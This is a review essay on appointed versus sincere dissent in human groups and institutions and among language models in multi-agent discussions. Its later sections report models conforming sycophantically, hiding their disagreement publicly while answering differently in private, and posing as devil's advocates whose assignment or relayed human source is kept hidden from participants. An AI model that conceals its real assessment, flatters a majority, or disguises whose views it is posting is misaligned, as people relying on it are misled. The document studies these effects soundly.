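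Chanin and Simko repeated the 1986 design with a computer business game in place of the written case. They criticised the original for relying on judges' opinions and argued that a game can measure results directly. But they measured how much each group spent on factories and research, which shows a long-term outlook but not whether the spending paid off. Groups using dialectical inquiry spent the most. Participants were also more satisfied with both conflict methods than with consensus, the reverse of the 1986 finding. Each method had only four groups of students and two of managers, so one unusual group could have changed either result.

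Tasks where some answers are better than others give a firmer test of whether an appointed devil's advocate helps. In *Implications of an Assigned Devil's Advocate Role in a Negotiations Context*, a University of Pennsylvania thesis, Kasi (2018) put 148 people into groups of four to solve a puzzle about surviving a shipwreck. Groups with an appointed advocate gave more accurate solutions than groups without one. Their members felt less united but trusted each other about as much.

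Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, gave each group member a clue that nobody else had, so that a group could identify the best option only by pooling its clues. Groups often fail at this because they keep discussing what everyone already knows. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal friction. The decisions may have been better because defending a choice makes people share everything they know. Waddell and colleagues recommend the technique only for teams already used to criticising each other constructively, and suspect that it helps less when the clues are harder to combine.

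It is less clear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups working on a planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but dialectical inquiry took less time (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*). Fjermestad reviewed 52 studies from five decades and found that experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case studies inside organisations supported dialectical inquiry (*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, 2019). Fjermestad notes that managers helped lead the real cases, whereas the experiments, mostly with students, left leadership out. Some of the cases supporting dialectical inquiry also come from consultants who developed it and had reason to want it to succeed.

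### A weak comparison in the early research

Charles Schwenk pooled the early experiments in a meta-analysis in 1990. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it showed that individuals who had encountered a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who hadn't. Much of this evidence comes from individuals rather than from groups arguing over a decision.

The usual baseline was the *expert approach*, in which staff experts analyse a problem and propose a strategy that nobody criticises. Valacich and Schwenk summed up two decades of work as showing that the devil's advocate and dialectical procedures both improve on this. In one such experiment, *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984), people wrote recommendations for a company described in a case. They received the expert, devil's advocate or dialectical treatment on paper or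 on video, so none of them faced an advocate in person.

People who get a critique along with a proposal have more material to consider, and some of the benefit may come from that extra material rather than from the opposition. Similarly, most of debate's advantage over a single adviser came from hearing a case for each answer. A fairer control would give people the proposal and a second document, the same length as the critique, that tries to improve the proposal.

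Other early experiments resembled a meeting even less. Schweiger and Finger (1984) noted that much of the research used a task in which people learn to predict a value from several indicators. The results conflicted, and Schweiger and Finger found signs that the order of presentation affected them. They seriously questioned whether earlier researchers had implemented the two procedures properly.

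The comparisons with consensus are therefore better evidence about real groups than the meta-analysis is. But unlike the consensus groups, the conflict groups also split in two, followed set steps, and had one half examine the other half's work. Any of these differences might have helped even if no one had played an assigned role.

### The same words from someone who means them

All of those experiments compared an appointed advocate with no organised dissent. Nemeth wanted to know how an advocate compares with somebody who really disagrees. In 1998, she and three graduate students at Berkeley began an experiment that kept the arguments identical and changed only what listeners knew about the person making them. She describes it in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

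In an experiment by Nemeth, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight ranges between "$1 to $75,000" and "over $525,000". Nemeth knew from earlier tests that everyone would start below $150,000. The messages each participant received were scripted. Two of the supposed colleagues always agreed with the participant. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, sincerely argued for a large sum, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

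Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers sorted them by where they came from and which side they favoured. People who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides about equally. Those who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position. Nemeth concluded that the advocate had led them to convince themselves that they had been right all along, an effect psychologists call *bolstering*.

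That conclusion comes from comparing the advocate with a sincere dissenter. The comparison shows that the advocate was a poor substitute, but not that people became more stubborn than they would have been with no dissenter. The study also measured the thoughts people listed about a case with no correct award. Balanced thinking is usually a good sign, but if the low award was fair, the people who found more reasons for it weren't making a mistake.

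The script was a strength of the design because it kept people from arguing less well for a view they didn't hold. The difference must therefore have come from how people treated arguments that they knew somebody had been told to make.

### When everyone knows the advocate agrees with herself

If listeners discount an advocate because she may not believe what she is saying, telling them that she does believe it should solve the problem. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds, and the dissenter was an accomplice typing from a script. There were four conditions:

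| The dissenter's role | What the group knew about her own view |
|---|---|
| Sincere dissenter | She believed what she argued |
| Appointed advocate | Nothing |
| Appointed advocate | She agreed with the majority |
| Appointed advocate | She believed what she argued |

Participants then wrote down as many solutions to the problem as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than those in each of the other three conditions. It made no significant difference whether the group knew the advocate's view, or what that view was.

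The surprising comparison is between the first and last rows. In both, the speaker said the same words and the group knew the speaker meant them. The only difference was whether the experimenter had asked the speaker to play devil's advocate.

A sensible listener usually has good reason to treat sincere and appointed dissent differently. Like the bookkeeper ordered to attack every set of accounts, an advocate who has to object gives the group no information just by objecting. But this can't explain the last row of the table, because once the group knows that the advocate held her view before the chair appointed her, her disagreement is as informative as anyone else's. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone who is playing a part. There is no point in trying to change an actor's mind, and an actor takes no personal risk by disagreeing. Participants may also have wondered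 whether the advocate would have kept arguing for eight rounds if nobody had asked her to.

The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right. It also doesn't show whether the advocates were better than having no dissenter, because every condition included one. The three kinds of advocate may have had different effects even though the experiment found no significant difference between them.

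A group may discount a habitual objector in the same way, even though nobody appointed her. If colleagues know that she argues against everything, they learn little about a particular plan from her objection. *Who Plays Devil's Advocate* (McIntyre, Hales and Moon, 2026) presents a 26-item questionnaire that measures how inclined someone is to take the role, tested in four studies with 1,481 people.

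Scripts also leave out most of an advocate's work, since in a real meeting she has to find the objections herself. She may search half-heartedly, which would widen the gap between her and a sincere dissenter, or she may search harder because her case is weak, as Lind and colleagues' law students did. Searching for objections may also change her own mind, much as tournament debaters shifted towards the side they had drawn.

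Nemeth approves of one laborious version of the role. In the interview with Schlitz, she described an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, that requires a memo against each purchase after its staff have decided to make it. The memo's writer spends several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, then answers questions about them. Nemeth called this "like a clone of authentic dissent". The writer is still assigned to attack a plan they may support, so Nemeth's objection seems to be to superficial role-play more than to assignment itself. She gave no figures on whether the memos improve the firm's investments.

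### Groups that already disagree

Another way to study sincere dissent is to find out what people think and put those who disagree in the same group. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey did this with 201 employees and managers in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002). In some three-person groups, all the members favoured the same option, while in others two members disagreed with the third. Groups of both kinds worked either with or without devil's advocacy, which gave four combinations. If the researchers divided the 67 groups evenly, each combination had about 17.

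The study measured what information people chose to look for. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Real disagreement prevented this more effectively than devil's advocacy did, and the researchers identified confidence as an important part of the reason. A group that feels sure of its choice sees little point in looking for evidence against it, and an advocate whom everyone knows to be acting may leave that confidence largely intact.

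Disagreement can help even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) had 135 three-person groups choose among four job candidates. Each member knew different facts, and a group could identify the best candidate only by combining them. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed did better, even if none of them had started out favouring the best candidate. People defending different wrong choices still had to bring up facts that the others lacked.

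Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep putting money into a failing course of action. Three-person groups repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. As before, some groups agreed at the start and some didn't, and some groups of each kind had a devil's advocate. Escalation fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and an advocate. This complicates the earlier results, which seem to put sincere dissent above the appointed kind.

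On this task, then, having people who disagreed wasn't enough. One possible reason is that the procedure gave a real minority permission to keep objecting after the first decision, when it might otherwise have given in, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that. Less escalation isn't always better, since a project that has lost money can still be the best place to spend more. Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether their groups' behaviour was rational rather than assuming that less persistence is an improvement.

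### Reconciling the two sets of results

Most of the disagreement between these studies disappears once we look at what each one compared.

| Study | Alternative to the advocate | What the researchers measured | How the advocate did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan | Consensus | Judged quality of assumptions and plans | Better |
| Waddell and colleagues | Free discussion | Quality of decision | Better |
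| Kasi | No advocate | Accuracy on a survival puzzle | Better |
| Nemeth's injury case | Sincere dissent | Number and balance of thoughts | Worse |
| Nemeth and colleagues | Sincere dissent | Number and quality of solutions | Worse |
| *Productive conflict in group decision making* | Real disagreement | Bias in the information sought | Worse |

An appointed advocate can be better than no dissent and worse than sincere dissent. Suppose a group with no dissenter finds 50 percent of the faults in a plan, a group with an appointed advocate finds 60 percent, and a group with a sincere dissenter finds 70 percent. Then every row of the table could be true.

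If advocates make people defend their first opinion, as the bolstering result suggests, groups with an advocate should do no better than others, yet they did. The two kinds of experiment may have tested different things under the same name. In Nemeth's, the experimenter asked a single member to take the opposite view, and participants then answered individually. In Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan's, half the group examined the other half's plan in detail, and the whole group then had to produce a joint recommendation. People can dismiss a colleague who is only playing a role more easily than a specific mistake she has found in their plan, such as a budget error.

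This suggests that an advocate is most useful for pointing out faults that the group can check for itself, because then it doesn't matter whether she believes what she says. On questions of judgement, such as what a victim's pain is worth, listeners have less to check and may rely more on whether the speaker believes the objection. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied how easily people could check an objection, but it agrees with the evidence on judges who check a critic's claims.

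A longer list of ideas or a more balanced search for information should lead to better decisions, but neither directly measures decision quality. Most experiments with a sincere dissenter measured these earlier steps, and most of those that measured decisions with an appointed advocate had no sincere dissenter for comparison. A better test would give real groups problems with known answers and compare groups that have no dissenter, an appointed one or a sincere one, with both kinds of dissenter given the same time to prepare.

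If a member of the group already disagrees, the chair should ask her to make her case rather than appoint somebody else as devil's advocate. Announcing her as the devil's advocate might make her less effective, going by the last row of Nemeth's four conditions, though Greitemeyer and colleagues' result gives some reason to use the procedure alongside real disagreement. If everyone agrees, the chair can't order anyone to disagree sincerely, but the evidence favours appointing an advocate over having no opposition.

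### Standing offices

Some institutions have made the role permanent. In 1587 the Catholic Church gave an official the task of arguing against every candidate for sainthood, for instance by claiming that the miracles were fraudulent. His formal title was promoter of the faith, but people called him the devil's advocate. He was there to counter the bias of the decision-makers, including the pope, who often wanted to approve the candidate. He was only one safeguard in a process that could take decades or centuries.

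In *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*, John Paul II (1983) kept the title of promoter of the faith, the Church's devil's advocate, but changed the job. The promoter now chairs the meeting of theologians who assess a candidate for sainthood, votes in it and writes the report, and has no duty to oppose the candidate. Writers often say, mistakenly, that the Church abolished the office in 1983.

John Paul II canonised 482 people during his papacy, several times as many as all of his 20th-century predecessors together. Removing the devil's advocate's opposition may have contributed to the increase, but the same reform also simplified the whole procedure, and a pope who wanted more saints would have had reason both to remove the opposition and to approve more candidates. The increase also doesn't show that the decisions got worse, because there is no independent way to check who is a saint.

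The Church later invited a sincere opponent, the writer Christopher Hitchens, to argue against sainthood for Mother Teresa, whom he had called a fraud. It heard his case and decided it was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that his criticism led to better scrutiny anyway, but there is no way to know how the same officials would have judged her without him.

Israeli military intelligence has a devil's advocate unit, founded after the surprise attack that began the 1973 Yom Kippur War. Its staff question the main research department's assessments and argue for scenarios that others think unlikely. Its head is a colonel who reports directly to the chief of military intelligence, which should make the unit hard to silence.

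The IDF's devil's advocate unit didn't prevent another surprise on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza. According to a Channel 12 report cited in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the unit's head warned four times in the three weeks before the attack that Hamas could soon start a confrontation. Two of the warnings went in writing to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government.

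People seem to have ignored this advocate because objecting was his job. His four warnings in three weeks suggest that he meant them, which would make him like Nemeth's advocate who believed her own arguments. But sincere dissent from outside his unit also failed. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an email in which a sergeant in the signals intelligence unit 8200 warned that "the sword is coming". A lieutenant colonel had answered the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me."

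Commanders had other reasons to dismiss both of them. The army's own inquiry found that officers had misunderstood Hamas for decades and so underestimated its capabilities and intentions, according to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). A review in CTC Sentinel (2024), a journal published at the West Point military academy, concludes that the attack probably succeeded because of several problems that had built up among politicians and in the intelligence services, rather than one glaring failure. We can't test what would have happened that September without the unit, or if an ordinary analyst had given the same warnings.

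To judge the unit fairly, we would also need to know how often it had warned of attacks that never came. If it had predicted an attack every autumn, commanders had some excuse for discounting this warning. Its successes would also be hard to count, because if a warning had led the army to reinforce the border and Hamas had then called off the attack, the unit would have appeared wrong.

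## Appointed devil's advocates among language models

In a *multi-agent discussion*, language models read each other's answers and revise their own before a vote. A model that has the right answer may drop it to agree with the others, a problem that a devil's advocate seems well suited to fix.

Researchers call this readiness to agree *sycophancy*, a term they first used for models that tell users what they want to hear. To measure it between models, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read the discussions and score each model from 0, for reasoning independently, to 100, for only echoing the others. They also counted how often a model abandoned a right answer during a disagreement. The two measures correlated at 0.90 on common-sense questions. Part of this correlation is built in, because they told GPT-5-mini to look for answers that changed to match other models, and that is usually how a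 model loses a right answer. Sycophancy was lowest in the first round and grew over the discussion, so Yao and colleagues advise stopping after two or three rounds.

### Ordering a model to disagree

One model can be given the job of disagreeing, as Liang, He and colleagues did in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023). An affirmative debater gave an answer, a negative debater had to disagree with it, and a judge decided. The researchers also varied how strongly the debaters had to disagree, and found that a moderate level worked better than the maximum.

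Later tests that took into account the amount of computing used were less favourable. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) found in *Should we be going MAD?* that debate methods did not reliably beat sampling several answers and combining them. The 2023 method improved when they told its debaters to agree more often. According to Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found that a majority vote before any discussion explains much of the gain that others had credited to debate.

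A compulsory critic has also helped models to grade pieces of writing. *DEBATE* (2024) instructed one model to criticise the others' arguments, and its system beat earlier automatic graders on two benchmarks. That comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the critic contributed.

### Troublemakers and peacemakers

Yao and colleagues wrote eight prompts to vary how agreeable each model was. At one end, a "peacemaker" had to please the other models even at the cost of accuracy. At the other, a "troublemaker" had to put accuracy and honesty first, even if that meant disagreeing. A troublemaker could still agree if it judged the others to be right, so the experiment tested independence rather than forced opposition.

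The table shows accuracy on common-sense questions for groups of two, across every combination of prompts.

| Pair of models | No special prompts | Worst mix | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Qwen3-32B | 83.6% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.1% |

The two Qwen copies did worst when both were peacemakers. Their best mix beat the unprompted pair by only a quarter of a point, and the best of 45 mixes could easily be that far ahead by luck. No mix in the table matched a Qwen model working alone, which scored 85.5 percent.

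The prompts mattered more on MMLU-Pro, a harder test covering many subjects, where the best and worst mixes of Qwen and Llama were 5.9 points apart. Yao and colleagues recommend combining troublemakers with a peacemaker, since a group can't agree on an answer if none of its models will change theirs. This combination worked best in a group of three on the common-sense questions, but the pair of different models in the table did best with two troublemakers. The results are stronger evidence against making every model agreeable than for any particular mix.

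### Changing an answer without any pressure

A model may change its answer after a discussion for reasons other than conformity. To separate the causes, Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions: seeing nothing from the others, seeing their answers, and seeing their answers with reasons. The copies changed 37 percent of their answers even when they saw nothing from the others.

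Hao and colleagues counted a change as conformity only if a copy had kept its answer when it reconsidered alone, then switched to another copy's answer after seeing it. This happened in 960 cases, or 29 percent of those where the copy had kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. Conformity helped slightly more often than it hurt, since 349 of the switches corrected a mistake and 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The other 316 went from one wrong answer to another.

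Any remedy that makes models harder to persuade can prevent helpful switches as well as harmful ones. Hao and colleagues tried an instruction to think independently on the fifth of cases where a switch seemed most likely. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. When they used the answer key to find copies of the model that were right but likely to switch, the same kind of instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points. An appointed devil's advocate has no answer key, so it will argue against the majority whether the majority is right or wrong.

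Even a dissenter with the right answer may have little influence. In another test, Hao and colleagues showed a model made-up answers from four peers. The model was right 5.6 percent of the time when all four were wrong, 14 percent when one was right and 61 percent when two were.

A dissenter with the wrong answer can mislead a model if nobody contradicts it. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o a single peer with a wrong answer, on questions where it had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64 percent of the time when the peer only stated it, and 87 percent when the peer gave a plausible argument. The figures were 20 and 37 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 23 and 54 percent for Qwen3-Plus. A model that must oppose a correct majority has to write this kind of plausible argument for a wrong answer.

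### Thinking again alone

If models often change their answers without hearing from anyone, some of the benefit of discussion may come just from a second attempt. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested this with teams of ten copies of the same small model. In one condition, the copies read each other's work over three rounds. In another, each copy reviewed only its own work, and in a third, each read solutions to unrelated problems. All the teams then voted.

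| Task | Model | Discussion | Reviewing alone | Reading unrelated solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Mathematics | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Science and logic | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Science and logic | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Science and logic | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

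Discussion never beat reviewing alone, although it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. For Llama, the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. Hao and colleagues found that discussion didn't help GPT-4o either. The majority vote among its copies was right 77.35 percent of the time whether they reconsidered alone or read each other's reasoning, and reading each other's reasoning took 57 percent more tokens.

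The reasons for the failure differed between models. Qwen's copies mostly conformed, adopting the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5 percent of the time. On mathematics, Ministral's copies abandoned right answers 70 percent of the time after reading each other's work, yet they agreed with each other less than when they worked alone. An appointed dissenter might make Qwen's copies slower to agree, but it would give Ministral's copies one more confusing text to read.

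On those mathematics problems, at least one Ministral copy had the right answer 53 percent of the time, but the vote chose it only 21 percent of the time. The copies already disagreed a lot, but the team needed a way to recognise the right answer, such as a judge who could check the working. Bertalanič and Fortuna didn't test assigned roles, and larger models may be less easily confused.

### Dissent that models keep to themselves

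A discussion can also look unanimous when it isn't. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared what models said to their group with what they answered when asked separately and told that nobody would see the reply. A gap between the two shows that a model is holding something back, though the private reply may not be what it "believes".

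Their theory of when a group can recover from a wrong majority uses three rates. Let $c$ be how often a model that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway, and $a$ how often it then adopts that answer in private too. Let $\gamma$ be how much more often open disagreement moves models towards the right answer than away from it. A small minority with the right answer grows if

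$$(1-c)\,\gamma > c\,a, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad c < \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.6$ and $a = 0.5$, the right answer disappears if models hide their disagreement more than about 55 percent of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models on problems where each model held different clues. Telling the models to answer honestly made them hide less disagreement and gain more from discussion. The researchers then made four models always state their private answers. Only GPT-4o-mini benefited, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private. Requiring models to voice disagreement therefore helps only if they were hiding it. The theory doesn't cover objections that a model invents because it was told to object.

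Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, found traces of hidden disagreement inside models that had given in to a unanimous majority. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands?", and no one named the country. In all four models they tested, the model's internal activity still revealed the country it had originally settled on, even when it could no longer see its earlier answer.

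Organisers should collect the models' private answers before they appoint a dissenter. If one model already disagrees, they can ask it to make its case, as a chair should do in a human group. Organisers can also control which other models' answers each model reads. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a program to make this choice, and they report higher accuracy with fewer tokens.

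### An AI advocate in a human group

An AI model can also play devil's advocate for people, so no member of the group has to. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, with 350 people in 120 groups. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with advice from a separate AI system. The researchers had deliberately trained that system on skewed data, so it gave poor advice about Black defendants with few previous crimes.

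GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate, attacking either the system's advice or the group's majority opinion. In one style, it posted three short criticisms at the start. In the other, it followed the conversation and objected whenever someone argued for the position it was attacking.

Of the four advocates, only the one that followed the conversation and attacked the system's advice made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no advocate. The gain was small, and with four comparisons, a single result at $p = 0.047$ could be chance. The gain also came mainly from the ordinary cases, not from the defendants on whom the system's advice was worst. Attacking the majority opinion made no clear difference.

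The people in the most accurate groups gave their own performance the lowest ratings. They also found their teammates' information less useful than people in groups without an advocate did. Human devil's advocates had a similar effect in the management experiments, where groups made better decisions but liked the process less. Some participants said the AI asked interesting questions, but others ignored it when it repeated itself.

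### Speaking for a junior colleague

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues studied groups in which disagreeing was risky. They put 96 Koreans into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and told each junior that the seniors would influence the junior's pay. Written briefings steered the seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards a bold one.

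Each group did one task without AI and one with GPT-4o, which regularly posted objections to the majority view. In half the experiment, GPT-4o wrote all the objections itself. In the other half, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own without the seniors knowing. The table gives the juniors' average ratings out of 7.

| | No AI | AI's own objections | AI also relays the junior's views |
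|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Having the AI relay the junior's views was meant to protect the junior, but it made things worse. Seniors often disregarded the AI, and one explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior whose own words were in its message felt ignored too. When the AI raised only its own objections, juniors were glad to have another dissenter. A participant in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) likewise said an AI advocate made disagreeing less lonely.

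Each half of the experiment had only about 12 juniors, and the tasks had no right answer, so the ratings don't show whether the AI improved any decisions. The AI probably changed few of them, since groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80 percent of the time.

### Appointed or authentic

People who hear an AI devil's advocate know that it was appointed. Chiang and colleagues told participants that a devil's advocate would join them, and Lee and colleagues labelled every message from the AI. Nemeth suggested reasons why people discount an appointed human, and these also apply to an AI, which risks nothing by disagreeing. Chiang and colleagues hoped that a model could offer the "genuine" opposing views that human role-players lack. But their instructions fixed which position it had to attack, so the group could learn nothing from the mere fact that it objected.

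The relayed messages suggest that the label can also weaken a person's dissent. The seniors couldn't tell which messages came from the junior, so they dismissed the junior's messages along with the rest. This is only a rough test of authentic dissent, since the junior's opinion came from a briefing. The seniors might also have dismissed the same words if the junior had said them directly.

Organisers could try to avoid the discount by hiding the appointment. The prompt in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tells a model to argue for a rival to the group's favourite job applicant, without saying what kind of intervention it is making. It also forbids the model from inventing facts about the applicants. People who don't know about the assignment may listen more carefully, but they may also mistake the objection for the model's real assessment and give it too much weight.

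A more honest approach is to ask the model which option it favours before it learns what the group thinks, and have it speak only if it disagrees. The more often the model is right on such questions, the stronger the evidence its disagreement would provide, whether or not models can hold beliefs. Groups might still ignore the objection because it comes from an AI. To find out, researchers would need to give groups the same objection from a person, from a model that reached the view unprompted and from a model told to object. Lee and colleagues propose part of this test, comparing messages that people think come from a human with those they think come from an AI.
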